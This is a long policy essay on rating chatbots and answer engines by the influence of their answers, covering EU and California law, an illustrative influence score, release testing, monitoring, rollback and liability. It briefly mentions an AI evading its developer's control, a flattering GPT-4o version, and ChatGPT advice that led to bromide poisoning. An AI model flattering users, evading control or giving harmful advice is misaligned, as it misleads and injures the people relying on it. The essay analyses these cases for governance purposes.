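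The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks for their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation. The Code defines this as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, which fits the evidence on chatbots well. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a deliberate plan. A popular model that spreads the same unintentional error to a hundred million people would not obviously fit the definition, although the DSA could cover the service that delivers it.

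### Could mass misinformation be a catastrophe under California law?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Regardless of how many users a model has, the law applies if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

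The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
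- evading the control of its developer or user

If a chatbot tells people that two medicines are safe together and 60 of them die over a year, the number of deaths is high enough, but 60 private conversations may not count as a single incident. Even if a court treated them as one, bad medical advice isn't on the list. A bank run caused by a false forecast wouldn't qualify for the same reason, however much money people lost, and neither would a manipulated election.

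SB 53 can still apply to a read-only system, though not for text that is simply wrong. The law covers giving someone expert instructions for making a nerve agent, unless the information is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. It also counts theft by false pretences as theft, so a model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion through conversation alone, with no human supervising it, might be covered if the fraud counted as one incident.

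California deals with some of the remaining harm in SB 243, a separate law on companion chatbots. Operators, even those with few users, must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law applies based on the kind of relationship the product offers, which is a better fit for small services with vulnerable users than a threshold of 45 million users.

### The free-expression objection

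Unlike most laws about write access, laws about influence give governments a say over what people read. Limiting an agent's power to delete a database doesn't restrict anyone's speech, but an official who can describe an answer as a risk to "civic discourse" could press a company to favour the government's account of a war or an epidemic. Companies that face large fines may also go further than the law requires and refuse to discuss anything controversial.

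The concern is stronger when the regulator is political. Verfassungsblog calls the Commission's dual role as political body and DSA enforcer the system's "central vulnerability" and suggests considering independent oversight. It focuses mainly on pressure from the United States, which has imposed visa bans on European officials involved in regulating technology. The same arrangement could expose enforcement to pressure from European politicians.

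Supporters of the DSA can reply that a duty to assess and disclose doesn't dictate any answer. A company could inform the public by measuring and publishing how often its assistant is wrong about medicines, without changing any of the assistant's answers. Companies must also consider fundamental rights in their assessments, including freedom of expression, so an assistant that refuses every political question could be a risk to report.

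This reply works well for assessment, audits and access to data, but less well for the duty to reduce risks. Laureline Lemoine, a lawyer who supported the designation, told Jahangir that OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT's design, features and functioning in response to what it finds. Some of those changes would affect what the chatbot tells people. Requiring OpenAI to correct a false claim about a drug interaction is easier to defend than requiring it to reduce harm to civic discourse, because there is much more room to argue about which answers harm civic discourse.

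American courts have been wary even of laws that only require disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the requirement probably compelled companies to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to publish factual test results, such as an error rate on questions about medicines, would probably be easier to defend than a duty to report on political bias.

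U.S. courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. If higher courts decide that the answers are protected, American lawmakers will find it much harder to regulate them for their influence, and rules on tools and permissions will remain easier to pass.

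## How could informational harm be built into risk tiers and deployment thresholds?

An organisation could rate each system twice, once for the actions it can take and once for the influence of its answers, and use the higher score to set the tier. A system that only reads and answers would reach the top tier if enough people relied on it for serious decisions. This two-part rating combines ideas from medical device regulation, computer security and EU law in a new way. It is not an established standard, and its point values are only illustrative.

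### Why the higher score should set the tier

Some access-based schemes multiply their scores, which lets one low number cancel a high one. *Recursive Governance* uses the formula

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

where the maximum scores are 10 for impact, 5 for autonomy and 20 for tools. A system needs at least 15.2 to leave the lowest tier. The paper gives its own example of a read-only agent an autonomy score of 1. An answer engine with that score and the maximum for everything else would get 0.6 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. It would stay in the lowest tier however much harm its answers could do.

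Multiplying scores makes sense for steps that must all happen before anyone is harmed, since a wrong answer does no damage if nobody reads it. But a system's actions and its answers are separate ways of causing harm, and removing its write access doesn't make its answers safer. The total harm is closer to the sum of the two. Using the higher score is a reasonable shortcut because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum.

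Computer security has a similar rule, the "high water mark". NIST, the US standards agency, defines an information system as high-impact if it rates high on any one of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) applies the same principle to AI. It rates a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating sets the tier. Its list of high-consequence fields includes "mass communication at scale" alongside biological design and critical infrastructure, so a system could reach a high tier without any tools.

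However, their model would be hard to apply to a public answer engine. A system for general education starts as a candidate for the lowest tier, which allows anonymous use and requires no records. A homework assistant with 100 million users might stay there unless a reviewer classed it as mass communication. The top tier would be too restrictive, because it limits access to vetted organisations. That is sensible for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but an answer engine in the top tier mainly needs more reliable answers, and restricting access would take its correct answers away from the public.

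### How regulators already score information

For years, medical regulators have rated software by the importance of the information it provides. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* presents a matrix from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) whose highest category is IV.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
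|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The matrix puts software that only informs a doctor about a critical condition in the same category as software that diagnoses a minor one. But it doesn't factor in the number of patients, so a tool used in one clinic and a tool used in ten thousand can get the same rating.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) asks assessors to consider "information-related hazards", such as late or erroneous information, and the indirect harm that follows when people rely on it. It also asks them to consider whether the software is a single point of failure and how widely an update applies, from one patient to many countries. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) bases risk on how much weight people give an AI's output compared with other evidence,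 and on what happens if the resulting decision is wrong, including whether anyone could detect the error before it did harm.

Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider a system's reach when deciding whether to add a use to the Act's high-risk list, including how widely people use the system and whether it could harm many of them. It must also consider how dependent and vulnerable those people are and how easily the outcome could be reversed. Damage to health never counts as easily reversible. These are good criteria for an answer engine, but the Commission can only add systems intended for use in areas the Act already lists, which leaves out most general assistants.

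### An influence score

The influence score combines six factors: reach, exposure, the stakes of the subject, dependence on a single source, ease of checking, and the time needed to detect and reverse an error. Reach and exposure together give the number of people who receive answers on a subject each month.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| People who get answers on the subject each month (reach × exposure) | One per zero: 3 for 1,000, 6 for 1 million |
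| Stakes of the subject | 0 for inconvenience, 2 for a recoverable loss, 4 for serious injury, death or the result of an election |
| Dependence | 1 if most users rely on this system alone |
| Ease of checking | 1 if most users can't spot an error before it does harm |
| Time to detect and reverse an error | 0 for under 10 days, 1 for 10 to 99 days, 2 for 100 days or more |

A total of 7 or less is Low, 8 to 11 is Medium, and 12 or more is High. Each point stands for roughly a tenfold increase in potential harm, so adding points works like multiplying the underlying numbers, just as 1,000 × 100 has 3 + 2 zeros. The assessor scores each subject separately and keeps the highest total, because an engine that is harmless on sport may be dangerous on medicines.

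Dependence on one system matters because other sources can catch its mistakes. Aral and colleagues warn that AI search could move attention from many sources to "a single synthesis". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related argument about second opinions and peer review. It recommends classifying such risks separately from conventional safety risks and distinguishing systems that assist a decision from those that in practice make it.

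Some users can check information more easily than others. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that experts can compare sources and correct an error that others would miss, so the same interface may be safe for one person and unsafe for another. If half of an engine's users are pharmacists and half are patients, the assessor should base the score on the patients.

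The score deliberately leaves out how often the system is wrong. IMDRF says there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the other factors. An update can also change the error rate overnight, while the audience usually changes more slowly. A low error rate is a good reason to approve a release, but assessors can only know it if someone has measured it. IMDRF also recommends categorising software before taking its safeguards into account. The last factor in the table departs from that advice to reward operators that can fix mistakes quickly.

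The action score can come from an existing access-based scheme. A simple version rates a system Low if it can't change anything outside the conversation, Medium if its changes are small or reversible, and High if they are large and permanent. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, similarly propose a register that ranks agents by autonomy, reversibility and how far the damage could spread.

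### A refund agent and a health answer engine

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of ranking differ. A shop's refund agent can pay up to $50 to each of 200 customers a month without approval. The most it can lose is

200 × $50 = $10,000

A health answer engine has 100 million monthly users. In a given month, 1% of them ask a question about medicines, 1% of those answers are wrong, and people act on 1% of the wrong answers:

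100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100 harmful acts a month

| | Refund agent | Health answer engine |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Huang's access grid | 9 out of 9 | 1 out of 9 |
| Action score | Medium | Low |
| People | 2 | 6 |
| Stakes | 2 | 4 |
| Dependence | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of checking | 0 | 1 |
| Time to detect and reverse | 0 | 1 |
| Influence score | 5 (Low) | 13 (High) |
| Final tier | Medium | High |

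The access grid puts the refund agent far above the answer engine, and the two-part rating reverses the order.

Whether the engine does more harm depends on how bad the 100 acts are. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between different kinds of harm, but a break-even figure can still help. Since $10,000 ÷ 100 = $100, the engine does more damage if the average harmful act costs its victim more than $100. If one of the 100 acts led to a hospital stay costing $20,000, the average would be at least $200.

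This comparison understates the engine's risk, because it sets the refund agent's worst month against the engine's average month. If a faulty update made every answer about medicines wrong for a month, a million people would get a wrong answer. If 1% of them acted on it, there would be 10,000 harmful acts.

The engine's figures are also much less certain than the shop's. If any one of the four is ten times too high or too low, the true number of harmful acts is 10 or 1,000 a month, and the break-even cost is $1,000 or $10. At 10 acts a month, the refund agent could easily be the bigger problem if few of the acts cause injury. If all four are off by a factor of ten in the same direction, the number could be anywhere from one harmful act every eight years to a million a month. A tenfold change in the refund limit or the number of customers moves the shop's maximum loss to $1,000 or $100,000,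 but the shop chooses both numbers, whereas no setting caps how many people believe a wrong answer from the engine.

The tier is less sensitive than the estimate to changes in the inputs. The engine scores 12 and remains High with a tenth of the users or a tenth as many questions about medicines. If both change, it scores 11 and falls to Medium. Changing the error rate or the share of wrong answers that people act on doesn't alter the score. But near a boundary, two assessors who disagree by one point will put the same system in different tiers, so they should publish the score for each factor with the result.

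### What should trigger a review?

A tier assigned at launch can soon become outdated. It could be reviewed again when the system gains more users, moves into a sensitive subject, or has any change to its model or instructions that reaches everyone at once.

For user numbers, the EU's threshold of 45 million is simple to apply, but an operator could also derive one from the harm it wants to avoid. Nagaraj and Lee describe a method called reverse stress testing, in which a bank starts from its own failure and works backwards to what could cause it. Suppose the operator of the health engine decides that no single faulty update should cause more than 100 harmful acts, and it needs three days to notice and reverse one. In the worst case, every answer about medicines is wrong for three days of a 30-day month, so the number of harmful acts is

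users × 0.01 × 0.01 × (3 ÷ 30) = users ÷ 100,000

The system reaches the limit of 100 acts at 10 million users. If the operator needed a month to reverse the update, the threshold would fall to 1 million users. Before growing past the threshold, the operator would have to reduce the error's likely effects, respond faster, or accept a higher limit and explain why.

The trigger for sensitive subjects should depend on what people ask. People were already asking general chatbots about their symptoms before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about a third of American adults reported using AI for health information or advice. An operator could count health questions in its logs each month and begin a review when they pass a set number.

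DeVerna and colleagues recommend treating health questions as a separate, higher-stakes category and answering them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. That would keep out planted web pages, but it could also leave an engine unable to answer questions about a rare disease or a new drug. For elections, the review should come weeks before voting starts, since the number of political questions rises sharply at the end of a campaign. It should at least check answers about dates, registration and voting rules.

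Changes to the model or its instructions are the most urgent trigger because, as DeVerna and colleagues point out, they affect every query at once. According to Rödl & Partner's *The New Product Liability Directive and Innovations in AI*, EU product liability law already treats an AI system as a new product if an update substantially modifies it. For an answer engine, the trigger should cover a one-line edit to the system prompt as well as a new model, since one such edit made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations.

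Operators change their systems too often for a full review each time, so a practical rule would be to test every change automatically and require a person's approval only for large changes or failed tests. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) outlines such a system. If a score for toxic output exceeds a set limit, the software blocks the release and restores the last version that passed. A safety lead must then approve the fix. The same design would work with a limit on wrong answers about medicines, although the paper presents its scenarios as illustrations and doesn't test them.

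### Testing before and during release

Staged release means giving a new version to a small share of users first. The health engine's faulty update would cause about 333 harmful acts a day (10,000 ÷ 30) if it went to everyone, but about three if it went to 1% of users. The first stage also has to be big enough to reveal rare problems. For a harm that affects one user in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

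The operator must also measure what people conclude and do after using the system. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o on a sample of users, but the test recorded what they liked. An outcome trial would randomly assign people to the old or new version and later ask what they concluded and did. Suppose 5% of people reach a wrong conclusion with the old version and 6% with the new one. A trial with about 8,100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small number for a service with 100 million users, but detecting a difference in injuries would take far more people.

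Having a person check every answer would be slow and less reliable than it sounds. At a minute each, a million answers a month would take about 100 full-time reviewers, and users would have to wait. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) cites research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. As a system gets more accurate, its reviewers see fewer errors and become more likely to miss those that remain. The paper instead proposes several layers of monitoring under human supervision.

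Reviewers can learn more from a random sample. If experts check 10,000 answers and find that 1% are wrong, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 1.2%. The sample should cover different languages, because research that DeVerna and colleagues cite found that answers to health questions are less accurate and less consistent in languages other than English. It should also include extra questions on subjects that attract planted content.

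Outsiders should do some of this checking. Bank supervisors expect "effective challenge", which Nagaraj and Lee describe as criticism from independent experts who can spot a model's weaknesses, have a reason to look for them and can get them fixed. An auditor that the company pays and can replace may have little reason to look hard, and an outside academic may have no power to get weaknesses fixed.

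Public scorecards can add pressure on developers, but they need to measure the relevant risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine AI developers on the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. One of its tests for harmful manipulation measures how far models agree with statements from a mid-century questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes. A model could show no authoritarian attitudes on that questionnaire and still mislead people about their medicines.

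### Reports and rollback

Some harm will get past any test, and most of it currently leaves no public record. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride, part of table salt, out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment and never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what answers he had received.

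When a drug harms someone, doctors can file an adverse-event report, and the reports accumulate until a pattern appears. DeVerna and colleagues want a similar system for AI health advice, along with a right for users to obtain their own conversations. If 100 harmful acts a month are spread over 100 hospitals, each hospital sees about one a month and may not notice a pattern. If doctors report even 5% of them to a shared database, it will collect about 60 cases a year. Companies should contribute the cases they find, but they have little incentive to report their own failures, so users and doctors also need a way to report directly. The database would hold very private information, so it would need strict rules on who could see it.

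Operators should rehearse rollbacks, because at 333 harmful acts a day, a rollback that takes four days instead of one would allow about 1,000 more harmful acts. They should also test whether the old version still works with current data and tools.

Rollback can't help someone who has already taken the wrong pills. Nagaraj and Lee, writing about agents, argue that monitoring and reversal can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. For a few subjects, such as lethal drug combinations, an operator may therefore need fixed checks against a medical database before an answer appears. The operator could also use its logs to contact people who received a dangerous answer, as carmakers do in a recall.

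### Objections to rating influence

Testing an engine's accuracy requires someone to decide which answers are false, and a government could abuse that power. An assessor can assign the tier without deciding this, by counting users and judging the stakes. The tests can focus on questions with well-established answers, such as whether two drugs interact or when the polls close. Auditors could publish their answer keys after each test so that others can challenge them. This leaves political slant mostly untested, so it may be better to publish how an engine answers political questions than to grade its answers.

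For assessing risk, Toh and Jain prefer certification by an independent body to self-assessment by developers or thresholds set by law. Self-assessment is fast but nobody checks it, while legal thresholds carry authority but change slowly. An independent body would need access to the operator's logs, because only the operator knows how many people ask about medicines.

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) objects more fundamentally that sceptical users can easily check a chatbot's claims against competing sources. That is true of sceptics, but most people don't check, and competing products may share the same error. The argument is a good reason to lower the score where people do compare sources, which the dependence factor allows.

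Another objection is that a risk rating ignores benefits, including the false beliefs that a system corrects. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for some people. Suppose the million people who ask the health engine about medicines would otherwise get advice that is wrong 3% of the time, and would act on wrong advice as often as they do with the engine. That would lead to 300 harmful acts a month instead of 100, so each month of delay would result in 200 more.

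Benefits should therefore count heavily in the decision to release a system, as they do in the EU's criteria for high-risk uses. They shouldn't lower its tier, because the tier determines how carefully someone checks it. The engine in the example should be released promptly and monitored thoroughly, because monitoring could prevent some of the remaining 100 acts.

Randomised trials can give regulators evidence of harm even though it is very hard to prove that one answer caused one injury. A trial can show that a version makes people more likely to take the wrong dose without identifying which of them it affected. This answers the possible objection that regulators shouldn't act on effects they can't trace. Trials are much weaker for slow changes, such as a gradual loss of trust in doctors, and the case for costly controls is weaker there too.

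If too many systems rate High, the label loses its value and reviewers run out of time. A system with the maximum points for dependence and checking and 1 point for time reaches High at 100,000 people a month if its subjects involve serious injury, 10 million if they involve recoverable losses, and a billion if they involve only inconvenience. Most company chatbots would be Low or Medium. The big general assistants would all be High, but there are only a few. If reviewers were still overloaded, they could raise the cut-off.

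A company could also split one large service into many small ones to stay below a threshold. Liu and colleagues address a related problem by giving a group of connected agents the highest tier assigned to any of its members. For influence, the assessor would have to add up the users of every app that relies on the same model, since one fault could affect them all.

### Could product safety and consumer law do the job?

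The alternative is to leave access-based tiers as they are and let people who are harmed seek compensation. Liability has the advantage of covering small services as well as large ones, and it gives companies that expect to pay for mistakes a reason to prevent them without a regulator telling them how.

However, product liability law often doesn't cover information. The 2024 paper *Unsettled Law* explains that American courts have resisted treating information as a product, and that in cases about books, judges ask whether the book was readable, not whether it was accurate. The paper suggests that chatbots might deserve different treatment because they tailor each answer to one person.

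The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in a case about an Austrian newspaper. According to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*, a health column told readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the article was not a defective product, so the publisher wasn't liable without fault.

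The EU has since updated its rules, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers but still excludes information, according to the text published by the legal database Lexaris. A wrong answer about medicines could be either a software defect or mere information, and courts will have to decide which. As an example of what the rules cover, Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* describes a chatbot that induces someone to harm themselves. Victims won't need to prove negligence, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The Commission had also proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in October 2025, according to *Trustworthy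 Agentic AI* (2026).

Other legal routes may prove more useful. In May 2026, a court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about certain publishers. DeVerna and colleagues report that the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that telling users to check the results removed Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerns reputation, not health. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) argues that false information from a chatbot about a refund policy could count as a deficient service. This approach avoids the question of whether information is a product.

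Even generous liability rules would miss much of the harm from a popular answer engine. The health engine's 100 victims a month may never connect their illness to an answer they read weeks earlier, and few will have kept a copy. Nobody can sue over any one of the 10,000 votes that a slight political slant might change. A risk tier applies whether or not a victim comes forward, and the records it requires would also help victims who do sue.
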